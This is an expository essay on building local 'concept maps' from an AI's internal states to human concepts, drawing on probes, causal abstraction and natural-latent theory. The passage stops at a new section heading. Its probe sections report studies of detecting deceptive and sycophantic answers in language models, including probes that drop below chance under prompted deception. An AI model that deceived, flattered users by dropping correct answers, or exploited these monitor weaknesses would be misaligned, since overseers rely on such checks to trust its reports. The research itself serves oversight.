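# Gluing local concept maps into an atlas of an AI's world model

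## Concept maps that hold only in part of an AI's world model

An AI system that predicts its surroundings has internal variables that represent parts of those surroundings, along with rules for how they affect one another. Together these make up the system's *world model*. In a neural network, they emerge during training as patterns across thousands of numbers, and they may not correspond to anything people have a word for. To describe what the system represents as true, researchers need a translation, a function that takes a state of the AI and returns the value of a human concept, such as "this statement is true" or "the room is warm".

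The translations researchers have built so far often work well on one kind of input and go wrong on another. A *local concept map* is a translation that comes with a statement of where it holds. Its *region* is the set of states on which someone claims it holds, and an *overlap* is the set of states that two or more regions share. An *atlas* is a collection of maps whose regions together cover the whole space, with rules that relate the maps on their overlaps. Geometers use the same word for a set of maps of a curved surface. Whether concept maps can form an atlas in anything like that sense is unsettled, and almost nobody has studied the full case of an AI's world model and a person's concepts. The relevant results come from work on explanations of machines, causal models, and the internal geometry of networks.

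### Why anyone wants such a map

One reason to build a concept map is to find out what an AI believes. The best-known statement of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It concerns a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some sequences tamper with the cameras, so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really going on. The model may then contain the information that someone tampered with the cameras, even though the footage doesn't show it, and the problem is to extract that information. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The map has to start from the AI's own variables, because a map that only reproduced what a person would conclude from the footage would be wrong whenever the footage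 misled that person.

The other reason concerns goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is. The function refers to the states of one ontology, the set of things and states that a model recognises. If the agent comes to believe that a different ontology describes its environment more accurately, it has to translate its goals, which still refer to the old one. The paper calls this predicament an ontological crisis. It proposes that a programmer write a concrete ontology and a utility function by hand, and that a systematic procedure then carry the function over to other ontologies. An AI told to keep a house warm needs something like this if its own variables are temperature and humidity rather than warmth.

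### Where a map stops working

The most common concept map is a *probe*, a simple, usually linear function that researchers fit to a network's internal activations so that it outputs a score for some concept. Wang (2026) points out in *Gluing Explanations in Projective Interpretability* that researchers develop and check most explanations of a network on one subset of the data. For example, they train a probe on a particular distribution of text, or identify a circuit (a part of the network that does a recognisable job) for particular patterns of input. Researchers have to test how far the explanation holds beyond that subset.

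Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted truth probes to Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and carried over well to the other four. The probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandons its original answer to a science question and gives a different one after a user claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie. This odd definition of a lie partly explains the second result. A probe trained on this set scored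 about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which means it ranked most pairs of true and false statements in the wrong order.

The model may still have a general representation of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did about as well in each domain as the probe specialised for it, so the narrowness came from the specialised probes. But pushing the model's activations along the general probe's direction made performance slightly worse, while pushing along a domain-specific direction raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. A map can apparently detect truth in every domain without tracking anything the model uses when it answers.

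A region can also change with further training. In both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the flattering lies before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. After post-training, they scored 0.62 in the larger model and 0.59 in the smaller one.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows more closely where a border falls. Its training samples are labelled honest or deceptive by the system prompt alone, and the answers are byte-for-byte identical. On fresh samples of that kind, three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000. On a different data set in which context again defined the deception, four of the five scored above 0.95. On a role-playing set, where the deception lay in the content of the answer, the best probe reached only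 0.706. Yet a probe that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had fitted to Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.964 on role-playing. The paper suggests that model size explains the difference. If that is right, a region established on one model is weak evidence about the same concept in another.

A perfect score inside a region doesn't establish what the map measures outside it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows this for probes fitted only in contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In these contexts the true answer and the prescribed answer always coincide, so a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe are the same probe. In a deceptive context the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one. Earlier studies had found truth probes falling below chance, to 0.376 on average after one kind of reinforcement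 learning and to 0.374 under prompted deception. A probe that had tracked the prescribed answer all along would also produce such scores, and the paper found that a different linear probe could still recover the truth. In one comparison, two probes that were both perfect on held-out compliant examples scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

### A small example: warmth

As a toy example, suppose an AI tracks temperature *a*, a whole number from 0 to 3, and humidity *b*, a whole number from 0 to 2, giving twelve possible states. The human concept is warmth, meaning how warm the air feels. Humidity makes little difference to warmth in cool air, so a *cold-weather map*, valid when *a* is at most 2, gives warmth as *a*. Damp heat feels hotter than dry heat, so a *hot-weather map*, valid when *a* is at least 1, gives it as *a* + *b*. Each map is valid in nine states, and the two overlap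 on the six where *a* is 1 or 2.

| | *b* = 0 | *b* = 1 | *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | cold: 0 | cold: 0 | cold: 0 |
| *a* = 1 | cold: 1, hot: 1 | cold: 1, hot: 2 | cold: 1, hot: 3 |
| *a* = 2 | cold: 2, hot: 2 | cold: 2, hot: 3 | cold: 2, hot: 4 |
| *a* = 3 | hot: 3 | hot: 4 | hot: 5 |

### Translating before or after

One widely used test of whether either map is a correct account of the AI within its region compares two routes from the same starting state of the AI. The first is to let the AI's own dynamics run and then translate the result. The second is to translate the state first and then run a simpler set of dynamics on the human concept. In Wang's framework, an explanation has to make the two routes end in the same place, in which case mathematicians say that the diagram of the four steps *commutes*.

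Suppose the AI expects the air to cool by one step each hour while the humidity stays constant. In the state *a* = 3, *b* = 1, the hot-weather map gives 4. An hour later the state is *a* = 2, *b* = 1, and the map gives 3. Applying the rule "warmth falls by one each hour" to the first value also gives 3. The product of *a* and *b*, however, fails this test. The states (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have product 2, but an hour later they have become (0, 2) and (1, 1), with products 0 and 1, so no rule can predict the next product from the current one alone. A map that always gives the same number passes the test but is useless. The test can therefore rule out some bad maps, but someone still has to specify which concept they want.

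*Causal abstraction* asks for more: the two routes must still agree when somebody reaches in and changes things. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of values and a mechanism that computes its value from the others. An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. Let L be the detailed model, here the network, and H the simple one in human terms. Two translations connect them: τ turns a complete setting of L's variables into a setting of H's, and ω turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The requirement is that for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

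τ(Solve(Lᵢ)) = Solve(H_ω(i)),

where "Solve" means the values that the variables settle on once the intervention is in place. On the left one intervenes and then translates. On the right one translates the intervention and then carries it out in the simple model. For causal abstraction in the strict ("constructive") sense, each high-level variable must also have its own separate cluster of low-level variables behind it.

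In the warmth example, setting *a* to 3 and *b* to 1 by hand corresponds, under the hot-weather map, to setting warmth to 4. An hour later both routes give 3. Setting *a* to 3 and leaving *b* free corresponds to no single setting of warmth, which could then be 3, 4 or 5, so ω leaves that intervention out. The cold-weather map ignores humidity, so under that map setting *a* alone to 2 corresponds to setting warmth to 2.

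Geiger and colleagues let τ and ω be partial functions, so some states and some interventions have no translation. This lets the formal definition describe a map that holds only in a region. But they count the equation as false whenever the outcome is a state where τ is undefined. Under the cooling rule, an intervention that sets *a* to 1 leads an hour later to *a* = 0, which is outside the hot-weather region. So the hot-weather map can be a causal abstraction of this AI only for interventions that keep the AI inside the region, here those that set *a* to 2 or 3.

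#### Measuring how nearly the two routes agree

Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, and nobody can try every intervention on them, so researchers mostly use *interchange interventions*. They run the network on a "base" input and, partway through, overwrite some activations with the values those activations take on a different "source" input. This is useful because the simple model already specifies what the replacement values are supposed to mean.

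Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, then whether those two results are the same. In the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match. If the algorithm runs on the base input but uses the source's result for the first pair, neither pair counts as matching and the answer flips to "true". A network that implements this algorithm must also flip its answer when the source's activations are pasted into the neurons that supposedly encode the first comparison. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that matches the algorithm on every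 allowed swap, including 81³ (about 530,000) that replace both intermediate results at once.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes it as a graded measure of faithfulness and notes that a method for learning which directions in activation space to swap has made these tests practical in large language models. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the simple model abstracts the network exactly at 100%, and below that it does so approximately, to the degree the percentage indicates. The result depends on which swaps one samples, and it measures agreement only between final outputs.

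An average score over all swaps is not enough to distinguish a map that is excellent in one region from one that is mediocre everywhere. Suppose a map is flawless in a region that contains 90% of inputs, and that base and source are drawn independently. Both fall inside the region 81% of the time, so if every other swap fails, the map scores 0.81. A map that fails at random on 19% of swaps everywhere also scores 0.81.

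Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found such partial maps in GPT-2 small, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to add three numbers. Up to layer 4 of 12, the model represented the three numbers in separate places. At layer 11, only their sum remained. In between, every nontrivial hypothesis, such as that the network had already added the first two numbers, was only partly accurate. They concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs. Only the hypothesis that the network adds all three numbers at once, which treats it as a black box, scored perfectly at every layer. Earlier researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds without exception. Pîslar and colleagues thought this too rigid, since one failed swap is enough to reject a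 claim.

### Charts and atlases

No flat map can show a whole globe without tearing it somewhere. In geometry, a *chart* of a surface is a region of it together with a continuous, one-to-one assignment of coordinates to the points in that region, whose inverse is also continuous. An *atlas* is a set of charts whose regions cover the surface. Two charts are enough for a globe. A straight line from the north pole through any other point on the globe meets the plane of the equator at exactly one spot, which gives that point its coordinates. This chart misses only the north pole, which is covered by a second chart made the same way from the south pole.

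The overlap contains every point except the two poles, and each point in it has two pairs of coordinates. The *transition map* turns one pair into the other. For the two lamps, it sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*/(*x*² + *y*²), *y*/(*x*² + *y*²)). Points on the equator keep the same coordinates, and a point at distance 2 from the centre of the first sheet appears at distance ½ from the centre of the second.

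Where three charts A, B and C all overlap, converting coordinates from A to B and then from B to C must also give the same result as converting from A to C directly. This is the *cocycle condition*, and an ordinary atlas satisfies it automatically. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike (2026), in *Learning Tangent Bundles and Characteristic Classes with Autoencoder Atlases*, show why in a setting close to machine learning. Their charts are autoencoders, each with an encoder that compresses a data point into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the point from them. Converting from chart A to chart B means decoding with A and encoding the result with B. If the decoders are exact, A's decoder and B's decoder both return the original point, so C encodes the same point whether the route goes through B or directly from A.

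Trained autoencoders are never exact, so B's decoder passes a slightly different point to C. The middle chart's error carries into the result, and the full condition fails. Paluzo-Hidalgo and Ike prove that a coarser version still holds if the errors are small enough. Each transition has a sign, +1 if it preserves orientation and −1 if it reverses it, as a mirror does, and these signs still multiply correctly around every triple of charts.

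### Presheaves and sheaves

Charts supply coordinates, but a second piece of mathematics covers descriptions of any kind and the conditions under which local ones combine. A *presheaf* assigns to each region a set of descriptions, with a rule for restricting a description to a smaller region. Restricting in two steps must give the same result as restricting in one. In the standard example, which *Non-Hausdorff manifolds over locally ordered spaces via sheaf theory* (2025) also uses, the descriptions are continuous functions. If a function is defined on the interval from 0 to 3, restricting it to the interval from 1 to 2 means discarding its values elsewhere.

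The open intervals (0, 2) and (1, 3) overlap and together cover (0, 3). Two functions on (0, 3) that agree on both pieces are the same function, a property called *separation*. If a continuous function on (0, 2) and a continuous function on (1, 3) are equal between 1 and 2, then some continuous function on (0, 3) restricts to both. This property is called *gluing*, and *Sheaf and duality methods for analyzing multi-model systems* (2016) states it in much the same terms. A presheaf that has both properties, for every region and every way of covering it, is a *sheaf*. In a sheaf, local descriptions that agree on overlaps combine into exactly one global description.

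Either half of the sheaf condition can fail. If the only descriptions allowed are constant functions, gluing can fail on two intervals that do not touch. The function 0 on one and the function 1 on the other cannot disagree, because the intervals share no points, but no constant function restricts to both. *Generalized spaces for constructive algebra* (2020) gives constant functions as its example of a presheaf that is usually not a sheaf. Bounded functions can fail to glue even when the intervals overlap, since the function *f*(*x*) = *x* is bounded on every short interval but unbounded on the whole line. Separation fails if a description of the whole line is a function plus a label, red or blue, and restriction drops the label. A red description and a blue one with the same function then agree on every piece but are still different descriptions of the whole line.

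Wang applies this to AI by collecting, for each region of a system's inputs, all the explanations that work there. Restricting an explanation to a smaller region means forgetting the data outside it. This gives a presheaf, and whether it is a sheaf can be studied by proof. *Separation and Gluing of Explanations on Sites of Dynamical Systems* (Wang, 2026) proves separation for one version of the presheaf and shows that gluing fails in general.

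### Many states, one value

The main difference between a concept map and a chart in a geographer's atlas is that a chart is one-to-one, so its coordinates pick out a single place on the globe, while a concept map sends many states of the AI to one value of a human concept. This loss of detail is intended, because a description that kept every detail of the network would be as hard to understand as the network. Geiger and colleagues draw the same distinction within causal modelling. Rotating the axes used to describe a layer of neurons is a *bijective translation*, which loses no information and can be undone. Constructive abstraction is lossy because it can drop variables, merge several variables into one, or merge several values of a variable into one.

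Both warmth maps are lossy. The cold-weather map sends nine states to three values by dropping humidity. The hot-weather map sends nine states to five values, and a reading of 3 could come from (1, 2), (2, 1) or (3, 0). Neither map has a decoder that recovers the state from a reading. In an ordinary atlas, decoders produce the transition maps and make the cocycle condition hold automatically. For concept maps, neither the transition maps nor the cocycle condition is guaranteed, and a transition map exists only if one reading determines the other throughout the overlap.

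Researchers differ over how the local maps should relate to one another. Some try to avoid overlaps, either by looking for one map that works everywhere, which is the hope behind work on "natural latents" (summaries of the world that very different minds might share), or by dividing the inputs into separate regions, each with its own causal model. Others accept overlaps and look for functions that translate one map's readings into another's. Some, including Wang, are stricter and require a single explanation of the whole system that restricts to each local one. The most permissive approach treats the local maps as a network of causal models and adjusts them to one another until they agree.

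## Avoiding overlaps: one map everywhere, or separate regions

The two warmth maps give different readings in four of the states they share. Nobody would need rules for such cases if a single map covered all the AI's states correctly, or if each state belonged to exactly one map. There is serious research on both ideas, mostly mathematical for the first and experimental for the second.

### Concepts that any accurate model must contain

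Two models can make identical predictions with different hidden parts. Suppose two thermometers each show either "freezing" or "not freezing". Alice's model contains a hidden fact, whether it is really freezing, which is equally likely to be true or false. Each thermometer independently shows the right answer nine times in ten. Bob's model has no such fact. In his model, the first thermometer shows either reading with equal probability, and the second matches it 82% of the time. Both models give a probability of 41% to each of the two matching pairs of readings and 9% to each of the two mismatched pairs, so no experiment with these thermometers can tell the models apart. But someone who knows the value of every variable in Bob's model can't be sure whether Alice's hidden fact is true. For example, a "freezing" reading on the first thermometer alone makes it 90% likely.

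Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this kind of mismatch is impossible. Their two agents can both observe X₁ and X₂, and each agent explains these observables with a hidden variable of its own, a *latent* Λ. The agents give exactly the same probabilities to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other things. A latent can satisfy two conditions:

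- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The latent accounts for everything that connects the two observables.
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Alice's hidden fact and Bob's first reading both mediate between the thermometers, but neither is redundant. Temperature satisfies both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed molecular states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Either chunk reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk carry no further information about the other.

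The central theorem is that if Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. To prove this, suppose the conditions hold exactly and fix any value λ of Bob's latent. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Alice's latent therefore has just one possible value for each λ.

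If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the function from λ to Alice's value is a concept map, and it holds for every λ that the AI considers possible. The proof also shows how to compute it. The AI's model generates a possible observation X₁ from λ, and then f₁, the person's usual way of telling the concept's value from such an observation, is applied to X₁. The map can be lossy, since Bob's latent may contain far more than Alice's. The theorem requires only redundancy on Alice's side, so a coarse concept like warmth doesn't have to mediate anything. Wentworth and Lorell include mediation on her side because they require every agent's latent to explain fully how the observables are related.

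They also claim that these are the most general conditions that guarantee a translation. Suppose Alice wants her latent to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Bob could use X₁, which mediates trivially because knowing X₁ leaves nothing about it uncertain. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Her latent therefore satisfies the redundancy condition.

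This half of the theorem depends on which agents the guarantee has to cover. Bob, who treats one thermometer as the cause of the other, is a strange agent. If Alice knew that he was human, or a network with a particular training history, she could rule out many such latents, and her own might translate without being natural. If a concept fails the conditions, a translation isn't guaranteed, but one may still exist.

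Wentworth and Lorell also argue that trained systems will tend to have natural latents among their variables. The natural latent is the smallest summary that can connect X₁ with X₂, because every mediator determines it. It is also the largest summary that one can recover from either observable alone. They therefore expect two kinds of system to represent natural latents: those with limited bandwidth and those whose reasoning has to survive the loss of individual inputs. They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it.

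### How much error the theorem tolerates

Exact natural latents are rare, since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must be equal with probability 1. The theorem would have little use if it broke down at the first exception, but it degrades gradually. Let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent, in bits, that remains after someone sees only one of the observables. Let ε_med measure how far X₁ and X₂ are from independence given Bob's latent. For two observables, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after someone learns Bob's is at most

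ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for a biased coin. Carol knows nothing about the coin's bias, so she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is the mediator because the two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. The median of the first batch is the approximately redundant variable, since the second batch usually has the same median.

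Wentworth and Lorell calculated ε_red by averaging the remaining uncertainty about the first median over all possible results for the second batch, and got 0.058 bits. A rough check gives about the same number. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves serious uncertainty about the first median only if the coin is within 0.03 of fair. About 6% of coins are, and for those the uncertainty is roughly one bit. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero, and tracking them separately lowers the guarantee to 0.058 bits. The actual remaining uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

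The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. A batch with 510 heads and a batch with 900 heads have the same median but lead to very different predictions about the next batch. The bias rounded to a reasonable precision is a better candidate. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* illustrates this with a die, whose rounded bias can be estimated from either of two batches of 1,000 rolls. Rounding is necessary because no finite number of rolls determines every decimal place. Batching also helps, because the proven error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. Treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 rolls each is likely to give a much better guarantee than treating each roll as a separate observable.

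An older definition avoids the rounding. A *stochastic* natural latent doesn't have to be recoverable from each observable, as long as someone who has seen either one would learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other. This definition covers more cases but gives a less satisfying guarantee of translation. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a good stochastic latent always comes with a good deterministic one, but they later added a notice to the online version of *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw. In 2026, a computer-checked proof filled the gap by showing that the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most a constant times the total error of the stochastic one. The constant was 1,771 at first and is now 96, so a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic one with an error below 0.1 bits.

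### When the AI predicts better than the person

The error terms allow mediation and redundancy to hold approximately, but the two agents must still make exactly the same predictions. This is a problem because people most need a concept map for an AI that predicts things they can't. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about X₁ and X₂, so a person could look for a pair of observables on which they and the AI agree, even if the AI knows far more about everything else.

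The camera problem from ARC's report shows why that may not be enough. Let X₁ be the footage from a room and X₂ be what a visitor finds inside. A person who has never thought of tampering expects the two to match every time, so the concept "the people in the room are happy" looks perfectly redundant. Suppose the AI assigns a 5% probability to a mismatch. In its model, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are then two different variables, "the people look happy on camera" and "a visitor would find them happy", and the person's single concept doesn't correspond to either one in particular. Applying the recipe from the proof to generated footage gives what a person would conclude from the footage, which is the answer ARC wanted to avoid.

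Part of the guarantee survives if we calculate the redundancy error with the AI's probabilities instead of the person's. Suppose that happy and unhappy are equally likely and that mismatches occur equally often in both directions. Knowing what the visitor finds then leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty about what the footage shows, out of a possible 1 bit, so any mediating latent in the AI determines each version of the concept to within 0.29 bits. But much of that error falls in the cases where somebody has tampered with the cameras, and the person can't find it by examining their own model, in which the error is zero. Whether a concept translates depends on how redundant it is under the AI's probabilities, and measuring that already requires some access to the AI's predictions.

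### Evidence from separately trained networks

The theorem describes ideal agents, but Wentworth and Lorell think real systems mostly end up with similar representations. They note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hopeless unless they had already picked out most of the things a word might refer to. They also note that engineers can successfully merge separately trained networks.

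More recent results are stronger. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn to predict the representation of one observation from that of another. It proves that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data such as images and text, learn the same representation up to a single rotation if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. These observations play a role close to that of X₁ and X₂ in the theory of natural latents. If the pairs are worse, the mismatch between the networks is still bounded. Language models learn from worse pairs (different parts of one document), and LeCun gives this as the reason they come to resemble vision models only at large scale. A text network with 109 million parameters, trained on good pairs, matched two families of image networks more closely than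 did any of the language models in the comparison, the largest of which had 72 billion.

Trask (2026) reports in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* that another group found in November 2026 that a simple rotation and scaling relates the representations of different language models. The same rule applies to the whole space, without separate regions or overlaps, so both results favour the view that a single map can work everywhere.

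In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calibrated the usual similarity scores and found that overall similarity between models did not systematically increase with scale. Agreement about which items are close to which others did increase once the models were powerful enough. The researchers propose that models converge in these local neighbourhoods but not in their overall layout. This doesn't strictly contradict the other findings, since a rotation could fit well at every scale without the fit improving, but it weakens the case for a global map. Probes for truth also often fail to transfer from one kind of text to another, which weakens the case further.

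All of these studies compare networks with other networks. A rotation from one language model to another shows that the two models have similar variables, but not which of those variables, if any, matches what a person means by "happy".

### If a concept is natural only in one region

Mediation and redundancy are properties of a probability distribution, so we can check them on a region by restricting the distribution to it. Exact redundancy still holds after the restriction, because functions that are always equal are also equal on any part of the space. Mediation may fail. For example, two fair coins are independent, but if we keep only the cases with at least one head, a tail on the first coin implies a head on the second. Mediation still holds if the region is defined only by the latent's value, or by separate limits on X₁ and X₂.

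Suppose two such regions overlap, and each has a concept that is natural for the same pair of observables. If both concepts stay natural on the overlap, each is redundant and mediates there, so each determines the other. The theorem therefore gives a two-way transition map on the overlap. On this version of the view, regions can still overlap without causing problems.

Where the two warmth maps overlap, a cold-weather reading of 1 can occur with a hot-weather reading of 1, 2 or 3, so the two concepts can't both be natural latents for the same observables there. If they summarise different observables, the theorem doesn't relate them, even in states where both maps apply.

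With approximate latents, the error can also be small on average but large in one region. If a region has probability *p*, the average error inside it can be as large as the overall error divided by *p*. In Carol's case, the overall error is 0.058 and coins within 0.03 of fair have probability about 0.06, so the average error for those coins can be nearly a full bit. The guarantee is good for coins in general but almost useless to someone who handles only nearly fair ones, because the bias of a perfectly fair coin gives no information about which median will come up.

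### One causal model for each input

The other way to avoid overlaps started from experiments in which an abstraction only partly held. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Sentences such as "every silly professor sells not every book" contained many quantifiers and negations. A tree-shaped causal model gave the right answers by comparing the two sentences phrase by phrase. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the hardest test right, while a simpler network got 46%. By swapping internal representations between inputs, the researchers found that the BERT network's computation partly matched the tree, while the simpler network's didn't match it at all.

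Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation is mostly right, or could be completely misleading, when 70% of swaps succeed. An early answer was to search for the largest set of inputs without exceptions, an approach they credit to the 2021 work and a 2020 paper. They keep this idea but allow a region to contain some failures, up to a limit the researcher chooses, and use other causal models to try to explain the remaining inputs.

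#### How the models combine

Several causal models with the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables can be combined by dividing the inputs into cells, one for each model. The combined model contains all the intermediate variables. For each input, the intermediate variables of the model assigned to its cell take their usual values, and all the others take a null value, written ∅. Only one model applies to each input, whereas a mixture of causal models would give each of them some weight.

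Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with their addition task, calling the three numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. In a hypothetical division of the inputs, the network adds *x* and *y* first when *x* is at most 3, adds *y* and *z* first when *x* is 4 to 6, and otherwise adds all three at once. On the input (2, 5, 4), the first variable is 2 + 5 = 7, the other two are ∅, and the output is 7 + 4 = 11. On (5, 5, 4), the second variable is 5 + 4 = 9, the other two are ∅, and the output is 5 + 9 = 14. In the experiments, an algorithm chooses the division.

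The default for inputs that nothing else explains is the black-box hypothesis that the network adds everything at once, which never fails a swap. The *strength* of a combined model is the share of inputs not assigned to this default, and its *faithfulness* is its interchange intervention accuracy. A researcher can get perfect faithfulness by assigning every input to the default, or full strength by assigning every input to one detailed model and accepting the errors. The aim is to maximize strength at a chosen level of faithfulness.

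#### Choosing the cells

The algorithm starts by building an *evaluation graph* for each candidate causal model, with every input as a point. For each pair of inputs, the researchers do two swaps, with each input serving once as the base and once as the source. The line between the two points has weight 1 if the network and the causal model agree after both swaps, ½ if they agree after only one, and 0 if they agree after neither. The average weight over all pairs is the causal model's accuracy on that set of inputs. The addition task has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 inputs, so each graph has 499,500 pairs.

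Next, for each candidate model, the algorithm ranks the inputs by how well connected they are and adds them to a set in that order while the average weight stays at or above the chosen faithfulness. The model with the largest set gets that set as its cell. The algorithm then removes those inputs and repeats with the rest until every input is assigned or no model can explain any more of them. In an example with eight inputs and a required accuracy of 0.4, one model gets a cell of five inputs with an accuracy of 0.45. The other three inputs have no connections in the second model's graph and go to the default. This greedy procedure can miss the best division, so the coverage it finds is a lower bound on what is possible.

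#### What the experiments found

Pîslar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning it until it solved two tasks perfectly. For the addition task, they examined layer 7. They combined candidate models in which the layer stores a single number with candidates in which it stores the sum of two. When they required high faithfulness, these combinations explained more inputs than either member alone, and combining all the candidates explained the most. The advantage disappeared when they lowered the required faithfulness to 0.8.

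The other task was to evaluate logical expressions built from two truth values, X and Y, joined by "and" or "or", with an optional negation before X, before Y and before the whole expression. There are 64 possible inputs. The network might work from the inside outwards, or it might first move the outer negation inwards, so that "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y". At layer 10, with perfect faithfulness required, single models covered about half of the inputs or fewer. Combining a model in which the layer stores either X or whether X is negated with a model in which it stores the result of applying that negation covered 75%. Another combination, which used a variable from the moving-inwards method, covered 88%. When the required faithfulness was 0.8, every model covered all the inputs, alone or combined.

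Results like these are the strongest argument for dividing the inputs. A single accuracy score for layer 10 would have made several explanations look mediocre, while the combination provides a specific claim about each of 56 inputs and marks the other eight as unexplained. It also can't give two answers for the same input.

Some of the improvement is automatic, though. The algorithm starts with the largest cell that any single model can cover and only adds to it, so a combination can never cover less than its best member. Pîslar and colleagues also chose the cells using the same swaps that they then scored. A cell is only a list of inputs, so unless somebody finds a rule behind the list, it doesn't indicate which model applies to an untested input. The researchers could test every input when there were only 64 or 1,000, but that is impossible for ordinary text.

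### Swaps that cross the border

A more serious problem is that the algorithm scores swaps only between inputs in the same cell. With two cells of equal size, about half of all pairs of explained inputs have one input in each cell, and none of those pairs affects the score.

This can make an empty explanation look perfect. For example, one hypothesis might be that layer 10 stores the value of X, with the 32 inputs where X is true as its cell. Every swap inside this cell replaces "true" with "true", so the causal model's answer never changes, and neurons with no effect would pass every test. A second hypothesis might be that the layer stores the value of X after applying any negation in front of it. This value is "true" for 16 of the other 32 inputs, and if those form the second cell, useless neurons pass again. They would therefore cover 50% of the inputs with one model and 75% with two,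 at perfect faithfulness. The swaps that would reveal the problem, which replace "true" with "false", all cross a border between cells or involve inputs that neither model explains.

Pîslar and colleagues report these same percentages for single models and for their first combination. That may be a coincidence, since they trained their alignments to have the right effects, and the 88% is more than useless neurons could reach with two cells. But coverage and faithfulness alone can't rule out useless neurons as the explanation. A simple control would be to run the same algorithm on neurons known to have no effect, or to count how often the stored value changes in the swaps within each cell.

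One could defend saying nothing about the borders between regions. If the network uses different methods for different inputs, pasting an intermediate result from one method into the other may have no correct outcome. The definition of a combined model partly supports this. In the addition example, a source with *x* = 5 has ∅ in place of the sum of *x* and *y*. Swapping that value into a run with *x* = 2 leaves the causal model with no answer to compare with the network's.

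The combined model does make a prediction in the opposite direction, however. When *x* is 5, its output doesn't depend on the variable for *x* + *y*, so overwriting the corresponding activations shouldn't change the network's answer. If the answer does change, the network is still using that sum for inputs where the combined model doesn't. The prediction could easily fail, because Pîslar and colleagues reuse the alignment they learned for each model separately, and two alignments can share some directions in the network. They don't test these swaps or discuss the objection.

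The AI can also cross a border without any intervention. Suppose somebody removes the overlap between the warmth maps by using the cold-weather map when *a* is 0 or 1 and the hot-weather map when *a* is 2 or 3, so that every state has exactly one reading. While the AI stays in one cell, warmth still falls by one each hour as the air cools, so that cell's map passes its own test. But when the AI crosses the border from (2, 1) to (1, 1), the reading falls from 3 to 1. When it moves from (3, 0) to (2, 0), which are both in the hot-weather cell, the reading falls from 3 to 2. A person who knows only that the warmth is 3 can therefore no longer predict what it will be an hour later.

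## Translating between two maps where their regions overlap

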